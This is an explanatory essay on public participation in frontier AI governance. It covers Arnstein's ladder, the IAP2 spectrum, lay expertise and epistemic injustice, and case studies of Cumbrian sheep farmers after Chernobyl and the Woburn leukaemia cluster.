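# Public participation in frontier AI governance and who is recognised as competent to judge

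## What it means to take part, and what it means to be competent

Public participation in frontier AI governance means giving people outside the companies, ministries and specialist institutes some part in decisions about frontier AI, the usual name for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models can write, program and answer questions across many fields. Few organisations can build them. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe a small group of competing private companies, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude).

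Five decisions about these systems recur. Somebody has to decide how much risk of serious harm is acceptable, and whether a finished model is fit for release, to whom and with what restrictions. Companies decide how soon to train the next model and whether to wait for safety work to catch up. They also choose how a model behaves, such as what it refuses to do and how it handles politics. Companies and local officials decide where to put data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run the models. A data centre affects identifiable neighbours, while a decision to release a model reaches anyone who uses the model or deals with someone who does.

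### Three publics, and four ways of choosing from them

People who write about "the public" may mean any of three groups. The first is everyone in a town or country, most of whom have no special stake in the matter. The second is an affected community, the people who bear a particular harm or risk, who may share a street, an illness or a job. The third is organised stakeholders, such as companies, unions, charities and campaign groups, which have an interest in the outcome and often have staff to pursue it.

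Much of the writing on AI does not distinguish between the three. Cohen and Suzor use "public stakeholders" for all people and groups outside an AI firm that are affected by its products, depend on them or have an interest in them. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) counts every citizen as a stakeholder, since AI now affects healthcare, insurance and the media. Both definitions are reasonable descriptions, but they hide conflicts among the people they cover. Cohen and Suzor point out that a majority may value freedom from harassment and still fail to notice a threat to it that falls mainly on a marginalised group. An organisation that speaks for a community may also differ from it in makeup. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) reports that when US officials reviewed Model Cities, a 1960s federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods, they found that the residents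 taking part came more from the upwardly mobile working class than from the unemployed or the young.

How organisers choose participants largely determines which group turns up. Anyone can answer an open call, but few people do, and Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, describe those few as mostly policy insiders who already have a voice in the capital. When organisers invite participants, they can choose people with relevant knowledge, but they can also fill a committee with agreeable people. Arnstein gives the example of officials who placed a handful of the "worthy" poor on public boards, where these members were not accountable to anyone in the neighbourhood and could be outvoted by the others.

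Election gives participants a constituency, but not time or technical help. In Providence, Rhode Island, nearly all the elected residents were attending three to five meetings a week. They spent an hour discussing where to put six small playgrounds in a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. The city wanted four in the white district and two in the black one. When several black representatives objected, an official replied with a long account of costs per square foot that most of the residents plainly did not follow, and the residents endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that the budget allowed a fairer split.

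The remaining method is a lottery, or sortition, which organisers usually adjust so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and income. Athens chose a council of 500 citizens by lot every year. The French climate convention of 2019, which Ter-Minassian presents as a modern application of the same principle, drew 150 people to reflect the country on six traits. Citizens' assemblies on AI have since used the method. A lottery often leaves out people from small minorities. If one person in a thousand has a given illness, a simple draw of 150 people has about a one in seven chance of including anyone with it.

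### Arnstein's ladder and the IAP2 spectrum

A person can get onto a committee and still have no power over what it decides. Sherry Arnstein, who had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, thought officials hid this fact behind phrases like "citizen involvement". She defined participation as citizen power and called it an empty ritual when power is not redistributed. She ranked the kinds of participation she had seen on a ladder of eight rungs, according to how far citizens determine the result.

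1. **Manipulation.** Officials put people on rubber-stamp committees to "educate" them or to win their support.
2. **Therapy.** Officials set about curing the participants and leave the problem alone.
3. **Informing.** Information flows one way, from officials to citizens.
4. **Consultation.** Officials ask for opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings, with no assurance that they will use them.
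5. **Placation.** Citizens may advise, while officials keep the right to judge whether the advice is legitimate or feasible.
6. **Partnership.** Citizens and officials share the planning, under rules that neither side can change alone.
7. **Delegated power.** Citizens hold most of the seats, or a veto, over a particular programme.
8. **Citizen control.** Citizens govern a programme or an institution and manage it themselves.

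Arnstein called the bottom two rungs nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities reached any significant sharing of power, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced it. In Philadelphia, for example, a residents' council obtained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and the right to review every plan and settle any differences before the plan went to the city council. It also obtained more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own organisers, planners and technicians. The money deserves as much attention as the seats because, in Arnstein's view, a partnership works best when the citizens' group can hire and fire its own experts. The residents of Providence lacked that ability.

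She acknowledged the ladder's limits. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. The ladder also leaves out what she saw as the biggest obstacles to participation, which were racism and paternalism among those in power, poor communities' limited resources and knowledge, and the difficulty of organising a group that represents them. It measures only power, so a neighbourhood on the top rung can still make a bad decision.

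Professionals who run participation exercises mostly use a milder scale. Their professional body, the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), launched its spectrum in 1998, according to IAP2 Australasia's *IAP2 Spectrum Evolution*. The version in IAP2 (2018) has five levels, each with a promise from the sponsor to the public. The typical methods in the table come from another IAP2 chart and, for the upper three levels, from the City of Raleigh's *IAP2 Spectrum Explained*.

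| Level | What the sponsor promises | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | "We will keep you informed." | Fact sheets, websites, open houses |
| Consult | To keep people informed, listen to their concerns and report how their input influenced the decision | Public comment, surveys, focus groups |
| Involve | To make sure that people's concerns show up directly in the options, and to report back | Workshops, deliberative polling |
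| Collaborate | To seek the public's advice on solutions and adopt it "to the maximum extent possible" | Advisory committees, consensus building |
| Empower | "We will implement what you decide." | Citizens' juries, ballots |

Arnstein condemned the lower rungs when officials offered nothing more. IAP2 Australasia's *IAP2 Public Participation Spectrum* treats every level as legitimate, depending on the goals, time and resources. The spectrum therefore shows participation only at its best, as The Landscape Partnership notes, and has no place for a sham or a broken promise. For example, "collaborate" is worded in terms of what is "possible", and if the sponsor judges that, the arrangement could sit anywhere between placation and partnership on Arnstein's ladder. The choice of method doesn't guarantee a level of participation either. A citizens' jury belongs under "empower" only if the sponsor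 has committed to follow its verdict, and even a public pledge can be broken. The French president promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without a filter", but the government's 2021 law diluted several of them.

IAP2 may soon bring its spectrum a little closer to Arnstein's ladder. JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), written by a consultant who took part in the discussions, reports that a working group sent the association its final recommendations in late July 2026. The group recommended removing "inform" as a level, because one-way communication gives nobody any influence, and renaming the other four levels. The association had not adopted these changes when the consultant wrote.

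### Competent at what?

People often object to proposals for a higher rung of participation by saying that ordinary people don't know enough. Whether that is true depends on the task, and a decision about a risky technology involves at least three. The first is supplying facts, such as how often a model gives dangerous advice. The second is framing the question, which determines what counts as relevant evidence. The third is deciding what risk is acceptable.

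Suppose that a company wants to release a model that answers questions about medicines. A toxicologist tests it and finds one dangerous answer in 10,000. Nobody else involved could have produced that figure. But she wrote her test questions the way a careful adult would, and an assistant at a pharmacy counter, who has no degree, knows that the people who ask about doses are often exhausted parents who give a child's weight in pounds when the label wants kilograms. He could not have run the test, yet he can see that it tested the wrong thing. Whether one dangerous answer in 10,000 is a fair price for free advice to people who can't reach a doctor is a further matter, and neither her training nor his experience settles it. (It does take some knowledge to judge: a person who can't tell one in 10,000 from one in 100 will judge badly.)

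Arnstein gives a real case of the same kind. Planners in Denver saw poor residents paying too much at local shops and concluded that they needed consumer education. The residents answered that the shopkeepers were expensive but gave credit, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare or salary cheque. This information changed the problem from a lack of consumer education to a lack of places to borrow, so the planners dropped the education programme and agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

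Framing can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Repeated surveys in poor neighbourhoods reported that mothers wanted small playgrounds above all. Most of the women had answered without knowing their options, and had guessed that a small request was most likely to be granted. Arnstein suggests that they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. Cohen and Suzor see a similar risk when AI companies ask for public input, since the company chooses which questions are open and can leave out those that threaten its commercial aims.

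### Lay expertise and epistemic injustice

The Denver residents and the invented pharmacy assistant have lay expertise, which is relevant knowledge that people without credentials gain from experience or teach themselves. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans include some of it in their classification of expertise. Not everyone affected by a hazard has lay expertise, since a person can live beside one for years and know little about it. Someone with real practical knowledge can also be wrong about the hazard's cause.

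The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term epistemic injustice for what happens when others ignore such knowledge for bad reasons, which wrongs someone as a knower. She distinguishes two forms. One is testimonial injustice, in which a speaker gets less credibility than she deserves because the hearer is prejudiced (Fricker, 2007, *Testimonial Injustice*). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* retells her example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects Ripley over her fiancé's disappearance because Ripley has the rings that her fiancé told her he would never take off. The fiancé's father attributes her suspicion to female intuition and silences her. Prejudice can also operate before anyone speaks, when nobody thinks to ask the person.

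Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people are unfairly disadvantaged because society lacks the shared concepts they need to make sense of an important experience or explain it to others. For example, before doctors recognised post-partum depression as a serious condition, a woman who had it met suspicion from her husband, her friends and the doctors themselves. No single hearer need be at fault, because society as a whole lacks the concept.

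Testimonial injustice, on Fricker's account, requires prejudice. A hearer who makes an honest mistake about someone's credibility does them no injustice, and an engineer may likewise discount a stranger's opinion on a circuit the stranger has never studied. Outsiders often can't tell whether prejudice was involved. In one of Arnstein's examples of "therapy", a father in Pennsylvania took his seriously ill baby to a hospital, where a young doctor told him to go home and feed it sugar water. The baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to its child-care sessions for parents instead of investigating the hospital. The board treated his evidence about the hospital as evidence about him. If it did so because he was poor, he suffered testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, but if it only wanted to avoid a quarrel with the hospital,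 it failed him in some other way.

### The case for experts and the case for the public

The case for leaving decisions to experts starts from the point that scientific claims are established by testing, not by voting. Ter-Minassian, who sets out both sides, takes the argument from the French philosopher of science Étienne Klein. Democracy gives every voice equal weight, but science has to give more weight to people who know the subject, and outsiders easily misread the uncertainty and debate that scientific work requires. AI makes this harder because much of what the public hears exaggerates its threat or its promise, and because the technology changes faster than citizens can deliberate. Arnstein recorded further objections to community control, including that it costs more, is less efficient and lets opportunists inside a community exploit their neighbours, and she was right to tell her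 readers to take them seriously. Whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen is a factual question that few people can test, and a citizens' panel that overruled their measurements would make everyone less safe.

The case for public participation begins with the belief that people have a right to be involved in decisions that affect them. This is one of IAP2's core values, which the State of Oregon reproduces. Experts also have interests. Officials struggling to understand AI rely on the academics and business leaders who developed it or invested in it, and Aaronson and Moreno observe that these advisers often have a direct stake in whether and how governments regulate. Technical training also helps little with the choices that remain once the facts are known. Cohen and Suzor note that hardly anyone objects to "fairness" as a principle until somebody has to apply it and trade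 it off against something else.

Electing representatives does not always give people an adequate say in such choices. In the 1960s, Daniel P. Moynihan argued that city councils already represented voters. Adam Walinsky, whom Arnstein quotes, answered with the example of Bedford-Stuyvesant in New York, an area of 450,000 people with one high school. It had no member of Congress of its own until 1968, after a lawsuit. The case for relying on elected representatives is weaker still when a company makes the decision, since voters do not elect its board.

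Separating the three tasks resolves part of the disagreement. Ter-Minassian's example for the expert side is the COVID-19 lockdowns, when epidemiological expertise took precedence over public opinion. Epidemiologists could estimate how many people would die without a lockdown, but epidemiology has no method for deciding how much schooling and income to give up to prevent those deaths. The argument that public participation is too slow is better, because it would hold even if the public were perfectly well informed. The French convention needed seven sessions over several months, which is too slow for a decision about one model's release but not for setting, in advance, a level of risk above which no company may release anything.

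Control over framing the question is harder to share, because experts and affected people have equally good reasons to want it. A badly framed question wastes the experts' measurements, and whoever chooses the question can make affected people's evidence irrelevant before anyone has heard it.

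## Sheep farmers and radiation scientists in Cumbria after 1986

Sociologists who study expertise often discuss the hill farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England. Radioactive rain fell on the farmers' land in 1986, and government scientists gave them a badly wrong estimate of how long the trouble would last. The sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues carried out more than fifty interviews with farmers, farmers' wives, officials and scientists. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne (1992) used these interviews to argue that the farmers had good reasons to distrust the scientists, and he returned to the case in a 1996 chapter, *May the sheep safely graze?* Other sociologists agree that the scientists should have listened, but disagree about what made the farmers worth listening to.

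### A ban announced for three weeks

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986. In May, thunderstorms deposited radioactive caesium very unevenly over parts of upland Britain. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. Six weeks later, on 20 June, the Minister for Agriculture banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria. Scientists expected the caesium in the lambs to fall below the official limit in about three weeks.

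The farmers could tolerate a three-week ban, because hardly any hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. When the three weeks were up, the government extended the ban indefinitely over a smaller area. This was a much bigger problem, because each spring a hill farm produces more lambs than its small area of valley grass can support for long, so the farmer has to sell them by the autumn. More than 4,000 British farms were restricted at the time. In Cumbria the number fell from about 500 to 150 within three months. Those 150 farms were still restricted when Wynne published his paper in 1992, and a review he cites had found that they might remain so for years.

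To keep flocks from starving, the government let farmers mark contaminated lambs and sell them. A buyer could move a marked lamb to other land but couldn't slaughter it until its caesium level had fallen. Prices for marked sheep collapsed, and many lowland farmers bought them, waited, and resold them at a large profit. The scientists still believed caesium levels on the hills would soon drop and advised the hill farmers to wait before selling. Farmers who took this advice lost their compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

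### Caesium in clay and in peat

The scientists based their forecast on a sound observation about a different kind of soil. Rain leaves caesium on the grass, and lambs eat some of it. More rain washes the rest into the ground. In an alkaline clay soil, the caesium then binds chemically to the clay, so plant roots cannot take it up and the next growth of grass is clean. The lambs therefore take in caesium only once, and their levels fall as they graze on the new grass. On land like this, a forecast of a few weeks would have been reasonable.

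The Cumbrian fells, or hills, have acid, peaty soil in which caesium stays chemically mobile. Rain washes the caesium into the ground, roots draw it up into the grass, sheep eat the grass, and the cycle repeats. Radioactive decay reduces the contamination slowly, because caesium-137, the longer-lived of the two forms in the fallout, takes about thirty years to lose half its radioactivity.

Before 1986, scientists had studied physical processes in upland soils, such as erosion and how far material sinks into the ground, but not whether caesium in peat remains available to plants. They applied the result from clay soils to the fells without realising it, and it took them about two years of persistently high readings to discover the mistake. Wynne reports that they had given their reassurances without qualification and never admitted to a serious error.

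### What the farmers knew

Although the farmers had no special knowledge of caesium, they knew sheep, grass and the fells, and the scientists repeatedly gave advice or designed experiments that depended on those things.

One experiment tested bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. Researchers spread different amounts of it on different plots, fenced sheep into the plots, tested them at intervals and compared them with sheep on untreated ground. The farmers warned that hill sheep, which are used to roaming open land without fences even between farms, would lose condition if penned in, and that this would ruin the experiment. The researchers went ahead, but according to Wynne they later quietly abandoned the trials for the reason the farmers had given. In their published account, the researchers agree that the sheep lost weight but suggest that the bentonite may have caused it. Wynne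 objects that they ignored the possible effect of the fences. If sheep fenced on untreated ground also lost weight, the fences were probably the cause, but Wynne doesn't say whether they did.

The scientists' advice about feeding was worse. They told farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures, although the farms were short of valley grass. One farmer said that the valley would become a desert in days. Another said the ministry could not grasp that keeping the lambs there would also use up grass the breeding flock needed, and so damage the following year's lamb crop. An official expected contamination levels to fall once the sheep were eating imported feed such as straw, but the farmer who heard this had never known a sheep to eat straw.

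The farmers also saw how scientists arrived at their numbers. One described a day when 13 or 14 sheep in a batch failed the radiation test, and the tester measured them again and got the number down to three. The tester had to hold the counter against each animal's backside, which was difficult because the sheep jumped about. The readings still had some value, but these problems were hard to reconcile with the certainty of the ministry's public statements.

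Hill farmers learn their trade by word of mouth and apprenticeship, and nobody had written down most of what they knew. Wynne thinks this is largely why the scientists, who were used to knowledge in a standard, documented form, failed to recognise what the farmers knew. If he is right, the scientists would have ignored anyone whose knowledge was not written down, so the farmers may not have suffered testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, which requires prejudice against the speaker.

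### Why the farmers suspected Sellafield

The 150 farms lay in a crescent close to Sellafield, a nuclear complex that reprocesses used reactor fuel, and many farmers believed the caesium came from there. When interviewers asked why, the farmers often began to talk about 1957, and the interviewers didn't at first realise that this was an answer. That year a reactor on the site, then called Windscale, caught fire, burned for days and spread caesium and iodine over much the same hills. Farmers nearby had to pour away their milk for several weeks. The authorities kept a great deal secret, and the fuller extent of the cover-up emerged only after 1987. The farmers were explaining that the nuclear authorities' past treatment of them gave them no reason to believe those authorities' experts now.

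The scientists had a physical argument that the contamination had not come from Sellafield. Caesium-134, the other form in the fallout, halves in about two years, much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio of the caesium-137 signal to the caesium-134 signal rises as the material ages. (Wynne mistakenly gives caesium-134 a half-life of less than one year.) The ratio was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and would be nearly four to one after two years. The scientists expected about ten to one from Sellafield, where fuel usually sat for several years before reprocessing, and they reported that the deposits on the fells matched Chernobyl.

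For at least a year they presented this as conclusive. Only about half of the caesium later turned out to have come from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So the farmers who thought that some of it had been there all along were right, although Wynne gives no figure for Sellafield's share. They had asked the Ministry of Agriculture for readings taken on the fell tops before 1986, which would have tested the official claim. The ministry referred them to readings taken after the accident, and then to older ones from the coastal lowlands.

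Most farmers did not voice their suspicions in the newspapers. Sellafield was by far the largest employer in the area, and Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, recalls a farmer whose brother worked there. The farmer knew that blaming the plant would threaten his neighbours' jobs, but his farming friends further away were sure it was responsible. Wynne suggests that an attitude survey might well have recorded people in his position as "don't knows".

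### Distrust and the deficit model

Many scientists and policy makers in the 1980s believed that people rejected expert reassurances because they lacked the knowledge to understand them. Sociologists call this view the deficit model of public understanding. It implies that experts can win trust by explaining the science better.

Wynne argues that the farmers' distrust came from experience. They asked whether the scientists' predictions had come true, and whether the scientists paid attention to what other people knew and admitted mistakes. They also asked who the scientists worked for and how honest those organisations had been. These are sensible questions to ask about any adviser whose calculations you can't check. More scientific education might even have misled the farmers about the source of the caesium, because a farmer who understood the argument from the caesium ratio and trusted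 the people who made it would have concluded that none of the caesium came from Sellafield.

The farmers trusted researchers at the Merlewood laboratory in south Cumbria more than scientists from government and industry, because the Merlewood researchers soon became known for being more open about uncertainty and better at listening. This is good evidence for Wynne's argument, since the farmers' schooling cannot explain why they trusted one group more than the other.

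Wynne's evidence does not rule out some ignorance among the farmers. He accepts that they probably had unrealistic ideas of what science could do in such an emergency. Some of their accusations also contradicted each other. They said that the scientists had known all along how long the contamination would last, and also that the scientists were too arrogant to admit that they didn't know. Wynne considers the contradiction unimportant because he thinks that the farmers were defending their social identity as specialists in a demanding way of life when they made both accusations.

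*Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, questioned whether the story needed social identity at all. Most of the story makes sense without it, since official advice had cost the farmers money and had been wrong more than once. But the farmers' ties to people who worked at Sellafield can explain something that past errors can't, which is why those who suspected the plant refused to say so in public.

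Durant (2008) made a different criticism, that Wynne's work treats ordinary people as able to reflect on the limits of their own knowledge and experts as unable to. Wynne replied that he saw no inborn difference between the two groups. In his view, the more power people have, the less they reflect on their own assumptions, and in Cumbria the scientists had the power.

### Specialists without certificates

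Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, accept that the ministry's scientists should have learned from the farmers, but they dispute the lesson many readers had drawn. Sociologists had shown that useful technical knowledge exists outside the scientific profession, but had not said how far it extends. Collins and Evans argue that if anyone may count as an expert, there is no reason to give one person's answer to a technical question more weight than another's.

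They therefore classify people by what they can do in a particular field:

- A person with **no expertise** cannot follow the specialists well enough even to study them.
- A person with **interactional expertise** can talk with specialists in an informed way but cannot do their work. Sociologists who study physicists try to reach this level.
- A person with **contributory expertise** can add to the field itself.

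This classification does not depend on degrees. Perhaps a dozen scientists are deeply involved in a typical scientific dispute, and they hold the same qualifications as thousands of colleagues who are not. Collins and Evans conclude that scientists have no special authority outside their own specialisms, so that a chemist counts as a member of the public on questions about sheep.

The farmers had contributory expertise in the ecology of hill sheep. Collins and Evans call them experts without certificates and reject the label "lay". In their reading, Cumbria had two groups of specialists, and the scientists refused to learn from the farmers. For the two groups to combine their knowledge, only one needed enough interactional expertise to understand the other. The scientists could have acquired it by learning about hill farming, or an intermediary, such as a Greenpeace scientist, could have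 put the farmers' points in language that the ministry would take seriously.

Collins and Evans separate expertise from the right to a say by imagining that London financiers had bought the farms as a weekend resort just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have a stakeholder's claim to be heard, because they would own the sheep and bear the losses, but they would know nothing about sheep. The farmers would keep all their expertise despite having lost much of their stake.

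Collins and Evans also want a theory that sometimes recommends less public involvement. Their example is a 1984 demonstration in which Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask of the kind it used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman invited television viewers to conclude that the flasks were safe. Other experts noticed that the organisers had taken the wheels off the wagon carrying the flask and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels or further rails might have made the crash more damaging, which ordinary viewers could not have known. But the viewers had no chance to question anybody, so the example is stronger evidence against publicity stunts than against public participation.

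Their warning against generalising from Cumbria is more convincing. The abstract of *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that researchers have come to favour cases in which local knowledge outdid expert accounts. Cases chosen this way can't show how often local people are right. Collins and Evans list several public campaigns that got the science wrong, including Greenpeace's campaign against the disposal of the Brent Spar oil platform. Greenpeace later admitted that its scientific assessment had been incorrect.

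### Whether the farmers could have corrected the forecast

Collins and Evans claim too much when they credit the farmers with long experience of sheep exposed to radioactive waste. They reason that Sellafield had stood nearby since soon after the Second World War, but Wynne reports that hardly anyone had monitored the high fells or their sheep for radioactivity before 1986. The farmers could not have learned how caesium behaves from animals they didn't know were contaminated.

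If the scientists had consulted the farmers in May 1986, they could have avoided the fenced plots and the advice about straw and valley grass, and learned where the sheep they were testing had grazed. They would probably still have made the three-week forecast, because although every farmer knew that the fells were peaty, none had any reason to know that caesium stays mobile in peat.

Ecologists told Wynne's team that they had understood the problem and warned the government at the time, but that the official advisory system favoured a physicist's way of thinking and ignored them. They said this after the event, and Wynne calls the question of who knew what extremely complex. If they were right, the people best placed to correct the forecast already had degrees and posts, and the government consulted the wrong scientists. That fits Collins and Evans's view that a general scientific qualification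 is a poor guide to who should advise on a particular problem.

### Who decides what the question is

Wynne and the legal and science-policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff both answered Collins and Evans in 2003, Wynne in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* and Jasanoff in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*. Wynne restated his position in 2008. He denied ever claiming that the public knows better than scientists, and he accepted that trained scientists have the advantage on technical questions within their training. He objected that Collins and Evans, like the officials, start from a question that somebody has already chosen.

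It makes sense to ask who is expert enough to judge how large a risk is, but Wynne holds that deciding whether risk is the issue is not a specialist matter. Official institutions treated genetically modified crops as purely a question of scientific risk, for example, while Wynne thinks that people also care about who controls scientific work and whether its promoters exaggerate what they can predict. In his view, every citizen is entitled to help decide which of these concerns belong to the issue. He thinks that officials' habit of defining disputes as being about risk also explains why they keep giving up the deficit model and then reinventing it. Under that definition, anyone who disagrees with them appears to have misunderstood the risk.

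Jasanoff takes a similar position on framing. In *Technologies of Humility*, she names framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning as four subjects on which governments should examine what they don't know. In a later essay, she argues that more inclusive ways of framing policy questions would help to restore trust.

Collins and Evans are closer to this view than their dispute with Wynne suggests. They give all citizens political rights over technology, and they concede that experts may not have been asked the questions that matter to the public. But they want to keep the political part of a decision separate from the technical part. Wynne replies that the two are mixed in practice, because technical work already involves choices about what matters.

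The Cumbrian case supports Wynne on this point. The scientists tried to predict when caesium in the lambs would fall below the limit. A farmer deciding whether to sell also needed to know how wrong the prediction might be. Keeping the lambs made sense if levels were certain to fall soon, but if the scientists might be wrong by years, it made sense to sell while compensation was still available. Because the scientists left out the uncertainty, their answer was of little use for the farmers' decision, and a separate political debate about the farmers' rights would not have fixed that.

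The case gives much less support to Wynne's wider claim that every citizen should have a part in framing. The farmers were a small group doing specialised work, much as Collins and Evans describe them. The people who would have eaten the lamb hardly appear in Wynne's study, although the ban was meant to protect them from contaminated meat and their interest in a strict limit conflicted with the farmers' need to sell. The argument for giving those people a say depends on a democratic principle that the events in Cumbria neither confirm nor refute.

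## Polluted neighbourhoods in the United States and the experts they needed

Families in Woburn, Massachusetts, and residents of Norco, Louisiana, suspected that pollution was harming them and needed expert help to produce evidence that officials would consider. The Cumbrian farmers had no scientists working on their behalf, but the Woburn families found some at Harvard. Norco residents found a cheap instrument that let them send samples of their air to a laboratory.

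### Childhood leukaemia in Woburn

Woburn, a city of about 35,000 people near Boston, had made leather and chemicals for more than 130 years. In the 1960s it drilled two wells, G and H, which mainly supplied East Woburn, and residents there soon complained about the taste and smell. In 1972 doctors diagnosed leukaemia in Anne Anderson's three-year-old son, Jimmy. In Harvard School of Public Health's *A mother's crusade for clean water* (2013), Anderson recalls that she kept meeting other parents of children with leukaemia, at church and in the grocery store, and came to suspect the water. Some neighbours wanted her to keep quiet because they feared their homes would lose value. According to Kennedy's *Stalking Woburn's mystery killer*, officials tested the wells repeatedly and called the water unpleasant but safe, and most people dismissed Anderson as a distraught mother.

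In 1979 new tests found industrial solvents in both wells, and the state shut them. By then, residents had identified twelve children with leukaemia. *A Retrospective Study of Woburn* records that Anderson and her minister, Bruce Young, mapped the cases, and that Young asked the state to investigate. A Boston specialist had independently noticed that six of his young patients came from the same six blocks.

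The state's first study, published in 1981, confirmed the cluster. Woburn had twelve cases of childhood leukaemia between 1969 and 1979, compared with 5.3 expected from national rates, and six of the children lived in one of the city's six census tracts. The study could not establish whether the wells were responsible, because nobody had worked out which homes had received water from them. Young told The Harvard Crimson in 1984 that officials had said they lacked the money and staff to do more.

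### The Harvard survey

Residents had formed a group called For a Cleaner Environment (FACE), and in 1982 its members spoke at a seminar at Harvard's school of public health. Two statisticians there, Marvin Zelen and Stephen Lagakos, offered to study the city's health if FACE supplied volunteers to do the interviews. Between April and September, 235 volunteers telephoned 3,257 households and asked about pregnancies and childhood illnesses. Zelen and Lagakos estimated that the study would have cost $500,000 to $750,000 without volunteers.

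To find out who had received the water, the researchers used a model of the city's pipes built by state engineers. It estimated, month by month, how much of the supply in each of five zones had come from wells G and H. The researchers then scored each child by adding up the share for each year the child had lived in Woburn. For example, a child who spent two years in a house that took half its water from the wells, and one year in a house that took a quarter, would score 1.25. The researchers relied on hospital and registry diagnoses for leukaemia, not on the telephone interviews.

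Zelen and Lagakos presented their results to more than 200 residents in 1984. On average, the children with leukaemia had received 21 per cent of their water from the two wells, while a comparison group had received 10 per cent. Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen (1986) reported in *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn* that the water was linked to childhood leukaemia and, from 1970, to deaths around the time of birth. They also found links to some birth defects and to kidney and urinary disorders, but none to miscarriage.

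Anderson says this was when the people of Woburn admitted something was wrong: "You know, you don't mess with Harvard." She had been saying much the same for a decade. Harvard added real evidence, but her remark suggests its name also mattered.

### What other scientists objected to

The journal printed five replies with the article. The harshest was *Comment*, by the Harvard epidemiologist Brian MacMahon (1986). Six of the interviewers belonged to families of children with leukaemia, and some of them were involved in a lawsuit over the water. Lagakos and his colleagues had found that leaving out those six interviewers' results made almost no difference. MacMahon answered that removing six of 235 interviewers could hardly have made a difference, and that FACE members had also helped to train the rest.

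A more serious worry was that mothers in East Woburn, who knew about the wells, might recall or wrongly report more problems over the telephone than mothers elsewhere. The researchers had sought medical records for 96 of the reported disorders and obtained 66, of which 62 confirmed what the parents had said. Shanna Swan and James Robins were not fully reassured. At a waste site in California, two-thirds of the miscarriages and low birth weights reported by residents of the areas most likely to have been exposed had turned out to be errors, while researchers found no such errors in the comparison area. A second California study had found no such difference, so nobody could say whether over-reporting had occurred in Woburn.

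This objection hardly affects the leukaemia finding, which did not depend on anyone's memory. That finding had other weaknesses:

- The main test used only 17 cases, nine of them in children who had received water from the wells. By Ross Prentice's calculation, leaving out a single child would raise the probability of getting so strong a result by chance from 6 per cent to 42 per cent.
- Everyone already knew that the cases clustered in East Woburn, so anything else particular to East Woburn would also have appeared to be linked to leukaemia. Walter Rogan gave the local bank and post office as examples, and compared the exercise to painting a target around bullet holes.
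- Simply having received any of the water went with a threefold rise in the leukaemia rate. When MacMahon used the more precise scores, the average exposure went with only a twofold rise. If the water was the cause, he argued, better measurement should have strengthened the link.
- After the wells closed, new cases appeared in West Woburn, which had never received their water.
- None of the chemicals in the water was an accepted cause of leukaemia. A factory worker exposed to the main solvent at the legal limit would absorb about 1,000 times as much as someone drinking three litres of well water a day.

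Professional interviewers would not have fixed any of these five problems. Swan and Robins blamed many of the study's faults on a lack of funds, and complained that industry had spent heavily on criticising such studies when it could have paid for better ones. They were right that more money would have helped with the interviews and the unchecked medical records, but it could not have provided more cases of a rare disease in a small city.

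### The state's second study

The state then carried out a larger investigation, the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study* (1997). It covered 21 children diagnosed with leukaemia between 1969 and 1989 and matched each with two Woburn children of the same sex, race and age who did not have it. The researchers interviewed the families and used an improved model of the water supply. Their main results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of leukaemia in children with and without exposure to the water. A ratio of 1 means no link.

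| Period of exposure | Odds ratio | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before conception | 2.61 | 0.47 to 14.37 |
| Pregnancy | 8.33 | 0.73 to 94.67 |
| Birth to diagnosis | 1.18 | 0.28 to 5.05 |
| All three periods together | 2.39 | 0.54 to 10.59 |

Every range includes 1, so none of these ratios is statistically significant. However, the risk rose with the amount of well water a household received during the pregnancy, and that trend was significant. The department concluded that the leukaemia was associated with mothers' exposure, particularly during pregnancy, and found no apparent link with the water the children drank. A version of the study appeared in a scientific journal in 2002 as *A case-control study of childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts*.

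The second study strengthens the families' case but does not prove it. It also found that children who had been breast-fed had ten times the odds of leukaemia, a statistically significant result for which the department knew of no clear mechanism. With so few cases, a large effect can easily arise by chance, and this applies to the pregnancy result too.

This time, a citizens' advisory council commented on the research plan while the department was still developing it, and the report thanks FACE for its help.

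### Popular epidemiology

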